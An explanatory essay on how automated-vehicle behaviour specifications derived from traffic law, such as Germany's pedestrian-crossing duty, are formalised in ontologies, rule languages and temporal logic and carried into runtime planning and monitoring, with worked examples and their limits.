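# Carrying design-time behaviour specifications into the runtime decisions of automated vehicles

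## What engineers specify and what the vehicle knows while driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving under specified conditions. The term covers Level 3 and above on the scale of the standards body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At those levels the system steers, brakes and monitors the traffic itself, and a person at most has to take over when the system can no longer handle the situation. Because the system doesn't rely on a driver's judgement while it is driving, developers have to decide beforehand how the vehicle should behave. They decide what the traffic code's vaguer terms mean in a given situation and make assumptions about what pedestrians and other drivers will do.

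All this happens at design time, while people specify, build and test the system. At runtime, when the vehicle is on the road, software chooses each manoeuvre using lists of detected objects, map data, numerical costs and the weights of neural networks. Much of what the developers decided is not stored in any form that a program could look up.

### From sensor data to a manoeuvre

Engineers usually describe the driving software as a chain of perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including cyclists and red lights. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) defines prediction as forecasting the paths of other road users from their past movement and from context such as the shape of the road. The planner then works out a path for the vehicle that is safe, lawful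 and comfortable given those forecasts. It often consists of a behaviour planner, which picks a manoeuvre such as a lane change to the left, and a motion planner, which computes the exact trajectory.

A traffic rule can enter this chain in several places, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the main ones. In a no-passing zone, the software can remove overtaking from the list of available manoeuvres. A minimum following distance can become a hard constraint on the trajectory, *d* ≥ *d*<sub>min</sub>. A rule can also become a penalty in the planner's cost function, the formula that scores candidate trajectories. The planner will then break the rule whenever the gain in progress or comfort outweighs the penalty. The developers may want this for a minor rule, but a reader can't tell from the penalty's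 value alone whether they intended it.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain, or most of it, with one trained model that turns sensor data into driving decisions. Manas and Paschke cite two examples: DriveGPT4, which also produces explanations in ordinary language, and EMMA, a model from the robotaxi company Waymo that builds on Google's Gemini. Such a model need not contain an object list or a list of manoeuvres from which an engineer could delete overtaking. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models of this kind as estimators with up to trillions of interacting parameters, in effect a black box even to the engineers who built them. Modular systems differ in degree, since they also use neural networks, typically for perception, but they keep readable interfaces between the stages.

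### What a behaviour specification contains

*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour specification as a consistent set of requirements stating which manoeuvres the vehicle may perform under which conditions. Developers commonly state these conditions as scenarios. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, together with the actions and events that lead from one scene to the next. Each scene is a snapshot of the road, the objects on it, and the people and vehicles taking part in traffic.

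The operational design domain, which is easily confused with a behaviour specification, is the set of operating conditions for which developers designed the system: types of road, weather, speeds, and the capabilities of the vehicle's own sensors. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that it defines where a system may drive but not what the system must do there. They illustrate the missing detail with a lane change. "Steer left" is only a manoeuvre, and "change lanes to avoid an obstacle" adds a goal, but engineers can test the requirement only once it reads something like "change lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds", with criteria for success attached.

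Developers also have to derive the requirements. Salem and colleagues use the term norm behaviour for the general legal, social and ethical expectations of a driver, including their vagueness and conflicts. For example, passengers may expect the car to stop for a pedestrian only when a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian expects it to slow down early. Target behaviour is what the vehicle shall do in one specific scenario after the developers have resolved such conflicts. To derive it, they have to interpret norm behaviour and make assumptions, and both can be wrong.

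The main safety standard for errors of this kind is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise without a fault, while the older ISO 26262 series covers faults such as failed hardware or software bugs. These hazards can come from a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor with too short a range, or from an insufficiency of specification, which is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road triggers it. ISO's examples of the second are an incomplete headway requirement that lets a car follow too closely and an uncommon road sign left out of the specification. Nolte and colleagues add the case of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. If the developers never specified that hidden areas can contain people, the vehicle may pass the parked cars too fast to stop, even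 though every component works as designed.

ISO expects developers to identify these insufficiencies, evaluate their effects and keep the specification traceable, but it does not tell them how to specify behaviour. Salem and colleagues reasonably regard this as a weakness in the standard, since nobody can search for gaps in a specification that exists only in scattered documents and engineers' heads. ISO has approved a project for a second edition, and ISS, the Serbian standards body, lists a working-draft study that began on 3 July 2026.

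### One requirement in two forms

In Germany, section 26 of the road traffic regulation (StVO) requires drivers to yield to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a marked crossing. The word "foreseeably" is open to interpretation. Salem and colleagues, who worked through this requirement as an example, assumed that a pedestrian close to the crossing intends to cross, and they recorded that assumption next to the provision that made it necessary. A short chain of facts then leads to the manoeuvre, where a fact is a named statement about a scene that links things on the road to what the vehicle must do. In this chain, there is a valid crossing, a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian therefore intends to cross, and the vehicle must stop.

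These facts carry no probabilities, because the developer defines the scenario and so decides whether a pedestrian is there. Salem and colleagues argue that requirements should be specified first, under determined conditions, and uncertainty handled later, in the technical implementation. While driving, however, the vehicle has only the scene it perceives, which ISO describes as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

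For the runtime side, Autoware's *Crosswalk* documentation is unusually informative. Autoware is open-source driving software, and this module decides whether the vehicle should stop at a pedestrian crossing. It starts from detected objects, each with a class label and a predicted path, and from a crossing stored in the map. Around the crossing it lays an attention area, so as to include people who cross beside the markings. If an object's predicted path runs into that area, the module considers yielding to it and compares two times. *TTC* is the time the vehicle needs to reach the point where the two paths meet, and *TTV* is the time the pedestrian needs to reach the same point. The vehicle does not plan a stop if

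*TTC* + *m*<sub>1</sub> < *TTV*  or  *TTV* + *m*<sub>2</sub> < *TTC*.

The vehicle passes well ahead of the pedestrian in the first case and well behind in the second. The documentation's example uses margins of 4 seconds for *m*<sub>1</sub> and 13 seconds for *m*<sub>2</sub>. With these margins, a car 5 seconds from the meeting point would drive on ahead of a pedestrian 10 seconds from that point (5 + 4 is less than 10), but would stop for a pedestrian 8 seconds from it.

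Intention hardly figures in this, except in a rule meant to prevent deadlock. If someone stands still near the crossing for long enough, the module treats that person as having no intention to walk, and the vehicle drives on after waiting for a set time. In the German example, standing near the crossing is instead a sign of an intention to cross. Both assumptions are defensible, and they could coexist, with Autoware's limiting the German one. But the German assumption is recorded as the interpretation of a legal term, whereas Autoware's is recorded as a list of distances and a list of matching timeouts. Autoware's tutorial on the same behaviour, *Driving through a crosswalk*, leaves out intention. In it, the vehicle stops once for a pedestrian anywhere on the crossing and continues after a few seconds if its path is clear.

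Autoware's developers were not implementing section 26, so their code is not a failed translation of it, but it does show what happens to each part of the requirement in working software. The legal source is missing. For its comparison of arrival times, the documentation cites a 2013 paper by Sato and colleagues that models how drivers avoid risk around crossing pedestrians, which is evidence of what drivers do, not of what the law requires. The interpretation remains only as a threshold, and a reader who finds a margin of 4 seconds cannot tell whether it came from a court decision, a comfort study or a few hours of tuning. The assumption about people still determines when the car moves off, but the software does not represent it as an assumption and so cannot compare it with what the pedestrian does next.

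The module also contains information that the specification lacks. Perception sometimes mistakes a tree or a pole for a pedestrian, which can make the car brake suddenly, so the developers added an option to ignore stationary objects that newly appear at crossings with traffic lights. When this option is on, there is an exception to "yield to a pedestrian". Whether the exception is acceptable is a question about target behaviour, but the people who wrote the specification may not know about it.

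An end-to-end model does not have even explicit thresholds. A requirement can still influence such a model through its training data. For the pedestrian behind the parked cars, Nolte and colleagues suggest requiring the dataset to contain labelled hidden areas. The model then learns from examples selected with the requirement in mind, but what it learns is spread across its parameters, and engineers cannot read the requirement back out of them.

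### Consistency, conformance and validity

Software can deviate from its specification, and either one can fail to match the world. Saying that a system meets its specification addresses only the first problem.

Internal consistency means that the specification does not contradict itself. Suppose it forbids the vehicle to cross a solid line and also requires it to steer round any obstacle that blocks its lane. Both requirements are reasonable interpretations of good driving, and the software may follow each faithfully wherever it can. But no manoeuvre satisfies both when a broken-down van blocks the lane on a two-lane road with a solid centre line.

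Conformance means that the software does what the specification requires. Autoware's troubleshooting notes describe a small conformance failure. The module is designed not to yield while the pedestrians' light is red, but users report that the vehicle sometimes stops anyway. The rule is correct, and the likely cause is a map that doesn't link the light to the crossing.

Validity means that the specification fits the law and the road. In the pedestrian-crossing study by Salem and colleagues, the rules were consistent and a program drew the correct conclusions from them, but in a second scenario those conclusions led the car to hit a pedestrian who crossed just short of the marked area. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) describes more generally how a system that engineers have thoroughly verified against its specification can still fail its purpose, because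 every step from reality to specification involved deductions that may not hold. *Safe AI* (2022) calls a discrepancy between intended and specified functionality a semantic gap, and attributes it partly to handing over decisions that used to rest on human intuition or ethical judgement. ISO 21448 defines intended functionality as "specified functionality", which leaves no name for the difference between the two, although much of the standard is about finding it.

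The three properties need different checks. A program can prove consistency. Tests and runtime monitors can expose failures of conformance. Checking validity requires lawyers, domain experts and evidence from the road, and no proof about the specification can replace them.

### The gap and the proposed routes across it

Salem and colleagues covered only design time and left the question of how to implement the specified behaviour to future research. They described RuleFuser, a framework by Patrikar and colleagues that combines a rule-based planner with a learned one, as a promising way to bridge the different forms that knowledge takes at design time and at runtime.

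Developers can keep the legal source and the interpretation in a database outside the vehicle and link them to the relevant parameter. For the legal source, that is probably enough, since a car approaching a crossing has no use for a section number. The vehicle can observe on every trip whether people near a crossing behave as the developers assumed, but it can report a mismatch only if it stores the assumption in a form that a program can check. Nolte and colleagues want evidence against a development decision to trigger a re-evaluation and a software update and, in severe cases, the grounding of the fleet. This works only if someone can tell which decision the evidence contradicts.

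Manas and Paschke sort the existing methods largely by the form that the knowledge takes, from ontologies (machine-readable vocabularies over which a program can draw inferences) to reward functions and passages of law that a language model retrieves. The main routes are these:

- writing the specification so that a program can read it and every requirement leads back to its source and assumptions;
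- translating traffic rules into temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always" and "within three seconds", for use in monitors and planning constraints;
- storing rules and map knowledge that the vehicle queries while driving;
- ranking the rules, so that the planner can determine which to break when it cannot satisfy them all;
- combining a rule-based planner with a learned one;
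- training and checking language-based driving models with explicit rules;
- monitoring design-time assumptions while the vehicle drives;
- updating specification and software together as roads, laws and code change.

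## Turning traffic law into a traceable behaviour specification

The pedestrian-crossing example above comes from what Salem and colleagues call the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, a method for writing machine-readable specifications in which every requirement can be traced to its source. *Ein Beitrag zur durchgängigen, formalen Verhaltensspezifikation automatisierter Straßenfahrzeuge* (Salem, Haber and colleagues, 2022) described a first version in German, as part of a publicly funded project on verifying automated vehicles in cities. The method produces a formal model of the target behaviour for a chosen set of scenarios and a written explanation of why that behaviour should satisfy the law.

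### Norm behaviour and target behaviour

Conflicts within norm behaviour may become apparent only when someone describes a specific stretch of road and the people on it. Developers using the method therefore resolve these conflicts scenario by scenario, as they derive the target behaviour.

The 2022 version shows how this could settle the conflict between a solid line and a blocked lane. If the neighbouring lane is free, the developers may decide that the vehicle should cross the line and justify this with the German provision on necessity (section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences). If a court were to reject the justification later, as it might, the developers would at least know which decision to revisit.

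Because decisions are tied to scenarios, the specification covers only the scenarios that the developers considered, and no list of scenarios for open traffic can be complete. Salem and colleagues accept this limitation and say that the validity of the target behaviour depends on how representative the scenario catalogue is.

### From the traffic code to a legal conclusion

Developers first choose their knowledge sources, which include norms, such as traffic codes, court decisions or ethical guidelines, and sources that explain how to interpret them. For the crossing, Salem and colleagues used section 26 of the StVO and its administrative guideline, and took their method of interpretation from textbooks on German legal reasoning. They started with law because type approval in the European Union depends on compliance with local traffic rules, and because a manufacturer can be liable for a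 design defect. Each member state has its own rules on driving behaviour, so a specification for Germany does not carry over to France.

German lawyers set out an opinion on a case in four parts, and the method adopts them:

1. The premise poses the question. Lawyers usually phrase it so that the answer is yes or no, but here it is deliberately open: which duties does the driver have under section 26 in the two scenarios?
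2. The definition collects the relevant norms and the facts that make them apply. Besides the duty to yield in section 26, it cites the guideline, which requires zebra markings (sign 293) for a valid crossing. A blue sign (sign 350) also indicates one.
3. The subsumption compares the scenario with the definition. The markings and the sign are present, and so is a pedestrian near the crossing. On the assumption that this position signals an intention to cross, the vehicle must stop.
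4. The result answers the question. The driver must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary.

The opinion also records that the crossing lies in a built-up area, a precondition for a valid pedestrian crossing in Germany. Salem and colleagues found the definition especially useful in discussions between lawyers and engineers, because both could use the concept of a fact. Lawyers need facts to decide whether a norm applies, and engineers to connect objects on the road with a manoeuvre.

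### Two ontologies and a grid of zones

The second step turns this text into ontologies and rules. An ontology has to state facts that people would leave unsaid, because a program can't reason from them until someone has written them down. The 2022 version gives the example that a lane is part of a carriageway, so a vehicle driving in the lane is also driving on the carriageway.

Salem and colleagues use two ontologies written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). The operational domain ontology describes the surrounding roads, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. It separates a qualitative characteristic, such as a lane width that changes linearly, from its parameters, in this case the start and end widths. The behaviour specification ontology contains the facts, the vehicle's mission (such as following the road) and the manoeuvre options. A manoeuvre option combines a lateral manoeuvre, such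 as keeping or changing lane, with a longitudinal one, such as stopping or following the desired speed. This ontology also contains the knowledge sources, so an engineer can trace "keep lane and stop" back to section 26.

A grid of zones around the vehicle connects the two. The grid has three columns and four rows but specifies no distances in metres. The vehicle is in the middle column, with two rows ahead of it and one behind. Developers assign each object to a zone, and the rules refer to zones instead of coordinates. Developers refine the grid until the same one fits every scenario.

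### The four rules in two scenarios

The rules are if-then statements in the Semantic Web Rule Language (SWRL), which works on top of OWL. Salem and colleagues print four of them. In plain words:

1. If the zebra markings lie in the second zone straight ahead, the vehicle has captured the markings.
2. If the vehicle has captured the markings and the blue sign and is near the crossing, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
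3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the vehicle keeps its lane and stops.

In both scenarios, the vehicle approaches a T-junction with a pedestrian crossing. In scenario A, the pedestrian stands in the zone next to the crossing and is about to walk onto it. A reasoner, a program that draws inferences from ontologies and rules, applies the four rules and concludes that the vehicle must stop before the crossing.

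In scenario B, the pedestrian stands on the pavement between the vehicle and the crossing, and walks into the road short of the markings. This part of the pavement is a different zone, so the reasoner does not infer that a pedestrian is near the crossing. As a result, rule 3 does not infer an intention to cross, and rule 4 does not trigger a stop. The vehicle keeps its lane, follows its desired speed and hits the pedestrian.

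None of the four printed rules produces the manoeuvre "follow desired speed", which is the only alternative to stopping in the example and seems to be the default. If so, when the reasoner fails to infer a fact, the effect is the same as permission to drive on.

Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to their assumption about where a pedestrian stands. Their legal opinion allows a more exact diagnosis, because it treats the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenarios and concludes that the driver must yield in both. The opinion was therefore right about scenario B, and the error arose when "near" was replaced by "in the neighbouring zone".

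To repair the specification, they removed the location from the condition, so that a pedestrian anywhere in the scene satisfies it. German court decisions give this some support, since in some cases pedestrians were allowed to cross without using the markings. The table shows the effect.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario B after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid crossing | inferred | inferred | inferred |
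| Condition on the pedestrian | near the crossing: met | near the crossing: not met | present in the scene: met |
| Intention to cross | inferred | not inferred | inferred |
| Manoeuvre | stop | follow desired speed | stop |

The drawback is that the vehicle now stops for every pedestrian standing on the pavement close to a crossing, including someone looking at a phone. The legal opinion required only moderate speed and a stop if necessary, but rule 4 omits the "if necessary" condition. Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture to the scenario description, which would require new facts and rules. Autoware's timeout for people who stand still addresses the same problem in working software, though without reference to section 26.

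### Automated and expert checks

In the third step, the reasoner checks the ontologies and rules for contradictions. It found none in the original specification. People found the collision in scenario B by comparing the inferred manoeuvre with the one they expected.

The 2022 version showed the same limit with a different second scenario, in which a parked car hides the place where a pedestrian would step onto the crossing. Neither the ontology nor the rules contained the idea of a hidden area, so the reasoner could not detect a contradiction. Salem and colleagues conclude that a program can find only logical errors and that experts still have to examine every scenario. A smaller gap in the same example supports this conclusion, since Section 26 also protects people in wheelchairs but the formal rules refer only to pedestrians.

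The method distinguishes errors by what the developers have to revisit. If a rule is contradictory or imprecise, they return to the rules. If a concept is missing, such as the hidden area, they return to the ontology. If both seem sound and the behaviour still looks wrong, they have to reconsider the knowledge sources, perhaps by adding court decisions.

Salem and colleagues drew the rules as a Causal Behavior Graph for lawyers, who can't be expected to read SWRL. In this diagram, arrows lead from one fact to the next and finally to a manoeuvre. For systems engineers, they used a sequence diagram in SysML, a standard modelling language. It shows less of how the facts depend on each other, but engineers can link it to parts of the vehicle's architecture. They report that both diagrams helped in their own discussions, but they did not measure this.

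They also conclude that writing down the assumptions helped them identify the insufficiency in scenario B. The evidence for this is weak, because the same team wrote the rules and chose the scenario in which they failed, and nobody tried to find the error without the written record. The example better supports the more modest claim that, once the failure was known, the team could identify the one condition that caused it and change it without altering the others.

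### Rules in structured English

An ontology takes specialist skill to write. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road for Automated Driving* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) presents a language that stays closer to the wording of the law. Each rule has a cause and an effect, in the form "IF X, you MUST Y" or "you MUST NOT Y", with exceptions after "UNLESS". A cause can concern the surroundings, a behaviour such as overtaking, or another property such as visibility. The terms for the surroundings come from standard vocabularies for operational design domains, so engineers can match rules with test scenarios.

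The language also makes vagueness easier to find. "Distance to the junction is sufficient" and "distance to the junction is greater than 10 m" are both valid in it, but an engineer can check only the second without further data. Nobody can check an effect that starts with "be aware that", because awareness cannot be measured. Authors can still be vague in the language, however. The rewritten rule 162 of the UK Highway Code still requires a "suitable" gap ahead of the vehicle to be overtaken.

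Rewriting a rule can also change what it requires. Rule 236 forbids drivers from using fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced, and requires them to switch the lights off when it improves. In the version by Irvine and colleagues, the ban applies only in fog, so it doesn't forbid fog lights on a clear night. Their version also requires drivers to switch the lights on in fog with seriously reduced visibility, which the quoted rule does not. Both changes are easy to see by comparing the two texts, which is an advantage of a readable format. But the format has no place to record the reason for a change, so a reader can't tell whether Irvine and colleagues intended either one.

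In Salem and colleagues' method, the legal opinion provides that reason. The two approaches could be combined, with structured English as an intermediate stage between the legal opinion and the formal rules. Irvine and colleagues were developing a second level in symbolic logic, to be translated automatically from the first.

### Which facts the vehicle has to recognise

Salem and colleagues took the idea of facts and rules from the *Phenomenon-Signal Model* (Beck, Salem and colleagues, 2022), an earlier formalism for determining which information a vehicle must receive and understand to behave safely and lawfully. In this model, the vehicle's measurements establish indicators, such as an object's position, size or movement, and a set of indicators defines a fact. The vehicle can recognise the fact only if it already has the knowledge that gives those indicators a meaning. Beck and colleagues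 call this link a signal.

They write a capture as ?*s* and a fact as !*s*, where *s* is a sequence of indicators such as "cyclist, in the crossing zone". The signal is the stored expression ?<sup>−1</sup>*s* !*s*. Put after the capture, it cancels the question mark and leaves the fact:

?*s* ?<sup>−1</sup>*s* !*s* = !*s*.

If the vehicle lacks the signal, the capture remains a capture, and no rule about behaviour applies to it.

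Behavioural rules lead from facts to actions, for example from "crossing ahead" and "cyclist on the crossing" to braking. Structural rules describe how road users move from zone to zone and what the vehicle can see from where. Equivalence rules let one description replace another, so an object in the next zone also counts as an object ahead.

In the worked example, a vehicle and a cyclist approach the same crossing, each through an outer and an inner zone. The vehicle can see the cyclist's outer zone from its own outer zone, and the crossing from both of its zones. It can never see the cyclist's inner zone, which is right beside the crossing. Applying all the rules repeatedly produces a graph of how the situation can develop. Every path to braking includes a capture and a fact, while the paths to a collision include neither because the vehicle never notices the cyclist.

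Engineers can read two kinds of requirement from such a graph. One is for capabilities, such as recognising a cyclist on the crossing, which braking depends on. The other is for changes to the rules, which are needed as long as some path still leads to a collision. The older model therefore helps identify capabilities, a task the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis leaves to future work. However, the older model has no procedure for deriving the facts and rules from law. It is also coarse, because it treats any two objects in the same zone as colliding, and its graph shows the order of events but not their durations. Beck and colleagues planned to generate the graphs by computer, which they considered necessary for practical use.

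### Safety measures and risk

Neither formalism determines whether a repair is worth making. Under ISO 26262, engineers write a safety concept that lists measures against malfunctions, but ISO 21448 does not describe a counterpart for the hazards it covers. *Toward a Model-Based Approach for Behavioral Safety Concepts in Automated Driving*, from TU Braunschweig, proposes one. Developers model the target behaviour in a version of SysML adapted to automated driving, document their safety analyses in the same model, and link each insufficiency in the target behaviour to a safety measure for the whole vehicle. In scenario B, such a link might connect "pedestrian crosses short of the markings" to "approach more slowly". The proposal includes one worked scenario and a check against the objectives of ISO 21448.

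Choosing between measures also requires an estimate of risk. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) define risk as the usual combination of the probability and severity of harm. Their framework requires developers to estimate both for each hazardous event, compare the result with an acceptance criterion, and assess how much a proposed measure reduces the risk and how reliably the vehicle will carry out the measure. The framework does not set the criterion, because society has to negotiate it.

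The crossing study contains no such estimate. Stopping for everyone on the pavement removes the collision in scenario B, but it might cause other harm, for instance if drivers behind the car do not expect it to brake. The repair is a reasonable precaution, but there are no figures for either risk and nobody has assessed its benefit.

### Whether the law can be formalised

Salem and colleagues report that legal scholars do not generally consider it permissible to formalise the law, and cite a 2021 article by Gstöttner and colleagues and a 2022 book by Hans Steege. Steege also co-authored the crossing study, so the objection comes partly from within this field.

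Traffic law rests partly on vague terms. "Foreseeably" (*erkennbar* in German) has no fixed boundary, so courts can apply section 26 to cases that its drafters never considered. A rule with a fixed boundary lacks that flexibility. Lawyers have established methods for interpreting such terms, but these are less precise than the methods of a natural science, and the permissible ones vary between areas of law. The traffic code also addresses human drivers, so applying it to an automated vehicle already involves interpretation.

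Salem and colleagues reply that they do not claim to guarantee legal compliance. Their method makes the specified behaviour traceable to assumptions, which others can challenge if the vehicle breaks the law. They criticise methods that translate traffic rules directly into logic and so leave the assumptions implicit in the formulas.

The reply is sound but limited. A vehicle that approaches a crossing will either stop or drive on, so its software must contain a definite criterion for this, even if the criterion is spread over the weights of a neural network. If developers refused to formalise section 26, the software would still apply a definite criterion for "foreseeably", but nobody would have written it down. The objection has more force against anyone who presents the formal rules as the law itself, or who treats a successful consistency check as proof that the vehicle drives lawfully.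 Traceability also does not prevent the harm that even a well-documented misreading of section 26 can cause, because a court decides only after the vehicle has hit the pedestrian.

### Distance from a working vehicle

The study covers one section of the traffic code and two scenarios. Developers have to enter the objects of each scenario by hand, and the reasoner does not detect when they put a pedestrian in the wrong zone. It also infers many redundant statements, which a person has to sort out. Salem and colleagues expect similar scenarios to share requirements, but they say that a rule general enough for many scenarios gives less information about the assumptions behind any one of them.

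They also set out nine requirements for a behaviour specification, but their example leaves several untested. One is that developers can adapt the specification when expectations or technical limits change. The pedestrian repair is a small adaptation, but a new court decision could affect many rules at once, and no one has tried the method on such a case.

A planner could not use the four rules as they stand. "Near" and "moderate speed" have no numerical values in metres or km/h, because the team used only functional scenarios, which describe a situation in words without parameters. The facts also carry no probabilities, so they cannot represent a worn zebra crossing that the camera recognises with 60% confidence. The collision in scenario B is a conclusion drawn from the inferred manoeuvre, because the team did not run the specification in a vehicle or a driving simulator.

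OWL also has no built-in way to express time, so each rule describes a single scene. A rule can require the vehicle to stop when a pedestrian intends to cross, but it cannot require the vehicle to stay stopped until that pedestrian has reached the other side. Salem and colleagues suggest complementing OWL with temporal logic for more detailed scenarios.

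## Traffic rules in temporal logic as monitors and planning constraints

Unlike OWL, temporal logic has formulas that can require something to hold at every moment, at some later moment or for a set time. A program evaluates such a formula on a trace, a record of how the relevant quantities change from one time step to the next. The trace may come from a recorded drive, a simulation, or a trajectory that the planner proposes for the next few seconds. The same formula applies to all three, so developers can use it to test the software before release, and the vehicle can use it to reject unlawful plans on the road. The review *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) covers both uses, as well as the use of machine learning to infer such formulas.

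### Linear, metric and signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of steps, at each of which a basic statement such as "the light is red" is either true or false. Besides "and", "or", "not" and "implies" (→), it has four main operators:

- X *p* (next): *p* holds at the next step.
- G *p* (always): *p* holds now and at every later step.
- F *p* (eventually): *p* holds now or at some later step.
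- *p* U *q* (until): *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that.

The formula G(*red* → F *stopped*) requires the car to stop eventually whenever the light is red, but sets no time limit. Standard LTL assumes a trace that never ends, while a planner plans only a few seconds ahead. Some programs therefore repeat the last state of the plan forever. Others use a finite-trace version of LTL, in which every "eventually" must come true before the plan ends. Either way, the program rejects a plan that ends with the car still rolling toward a red light, even if the car would have stopped a second later.

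Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals, so F<sub>[0,3]</sub> *stopped* means "stopped within three seconds". The version used for traffic rules also has operators for the past. O<sub>[0,3]</sub> *p* (once) means that *p* held at some moment in the last three seconds, and P *p* (previously) means that it held one step ago. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies such operators to measured quantities, so a basic statement can be an inequality such as *v* ≤ 0.5 m/s.

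### Robustness of a crossing rule

If a rule is written with inequalities, a program can calculate by how much a trace meets or breaks it. This margin, called the formula's robustness, is positive if the rule holds and negative if it does not. The inequality *d* ≥ 3 has the margin *d* − 3, and *v* ≤ 0.5 has the margin 0.5 − *v*. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

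Consider a simplified rule for yielding at a crossing: while a pedestrian intends to cross (*p*), the vehicle must be at least 3 m from the crossing or be moving at no more than 0.5 m/s. Both thresholds are only illustrative. The formula is

G(*p* → (*d* ≥ 3 or *v* ≤ 0.5)).

Suppose a car brakes steadily at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s, starting 17 m from the crossing, and a pedestrian intends to cross throughout.

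| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed *v* (m/s) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance *d* (m) | 17 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| *d* − 3 | 14 | 7 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 − *v* | −7.5 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Larger of the two | 14 | 7 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The smallest value in the last row is −1, so the car breaks the rule, although it stops before the crossing. The violation occurs at 3 seconds, when the car is 2 m away and still moving at 2 m/s. If it had started braking 2 m earlier, the last row would be 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0.5, giving a robustness of 0.5.

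The −1 margin is in metres and the 0.5 margin is in metres per second, so engineers have to scale the quantities before comparing them. Sampling can also miss the lowest margin. In the second approach, the margin falls to about 0.05 between one-second samples, shortly before the car stops, when it is just outside the 3 m limit and still rolling at about 0.45 m/s.

The way a violation is measured can change which trajectory scores better. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, scores the rules on clearance from other vehicles by the worst single violation and offers the sum of all violations as an alternative. If one trajectory comes 1 m too close once and another is 0.3 m too close at ten successive samples, the worst-case score favours the second (0.3 against 1) and the sum favours the first (1 against 3). Chang and colleagues also had to add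 a distance term to the standard margin for leaving the drivable area, because that margin measured how much of the car's area lay outside, which stops increasing once the whole car has left the road.

### The safe-distance rule and its exception

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues expressed a set of German motorway rules in MTL, drawing on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first extracted each rule and restated it precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could review it. They then defined predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a scene, and combined them into formulas.

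Their safe-distance rule is written from the viewpoint of the automated vehicle and applies to every other vehicle within sensor range. With shortened names, it reads

G(*same lane* and *in front* and not O<sub>[0,3]</sub>(*cut in* and P(not *cut in*)) → *safe distance*).

If another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the automated vehicle must keep a safe distance, which the last predicate derives from both vehicles' speeds and assumed braking limits. As an exception, if another vehicle has just cut in and reduced the gap, the automated vehicle has three seconds to restore the safe distance.

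The expression inside O is true only at the step when the cut-in begins, meaning that the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not one step earlier. Otherwise, the three seconds would restart at every step while the other car straddled the lane marking. The exception therefore expires after three seconds even if the car takes four seconds to merge and is still between lanes. During the three seconds, the formula imposes no requirement on distance, so the automated vehicle could even move closer without breaking this rule, provided it restored the gap in time.

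Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed rule, and 37% complied with every rule tested. These figures are plausible because tailgating and speeding are common, but they could also mean that some thresholds are stricter than those a court would apply. Every vehicle passed the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes. Since the recordings contained no violations of these rules, this result shows that the formulas raised no false alarms but does not test whether they would detect a violation.

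Manas and colleagues report that the same group later formalised rules for intersections, including those on priority and traffic lights. One rule forbids a vehicle from endangering traffic on a priority road it is about to cross.

### Checking a manoeuvre before driving it

A monitor that evaluates a drive afterwards can support testing or a liability case, but it can't prevent a violation. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, check manoeuvres before the vehicle carries them out. Their program divides the free road around each obstacle into front, rear, left and right regions. It predicts how these regions will move over the next four seconds and links neighbouring regions into a graph. Each path through the graph is a candidate manoeuvre. A model checker, which tests whether a model satisfies a formula, accepts or rejects each candidate.

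The ban on overtaking on the right shows how this works. Let *b*, *r* and *f* mean that the automated vehicle is behind, to the right of, or in front of another vehicle. Outside congested traffic, the rule is

G not(*b* and X(*b* U (*r* U *f*))).

The formula forbids the sequence behind (*b*), right (*r*), in front (*f*), however long each stage lasts. The sequence *b*, *r*, *r*, *f* therefore violates it, but *b*, *b*, *r*, *b* does not, because the car moves to the right and then drops back.

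Each check took about 22 ms per obstacle on a desktop computer, partly because the program wrote a new file to disk every time. Using ten rules instead of three added little to the total time, but having more candidate manoeuvres added a lot. In a scenario with one pedestrian crossing, a time step of one second produced 139 candidates, and the rules excluded about 40% of them. Halving the time step produced 75,441 candidates. At the measured speed, checking all of them would take about half an hour for a plan that covers four seconds. However, Esterle and colleagues intend the planner to rank the candidates by cost and pursue only a few, and many of the 75,441 are near-duplicates that a better search would merge.

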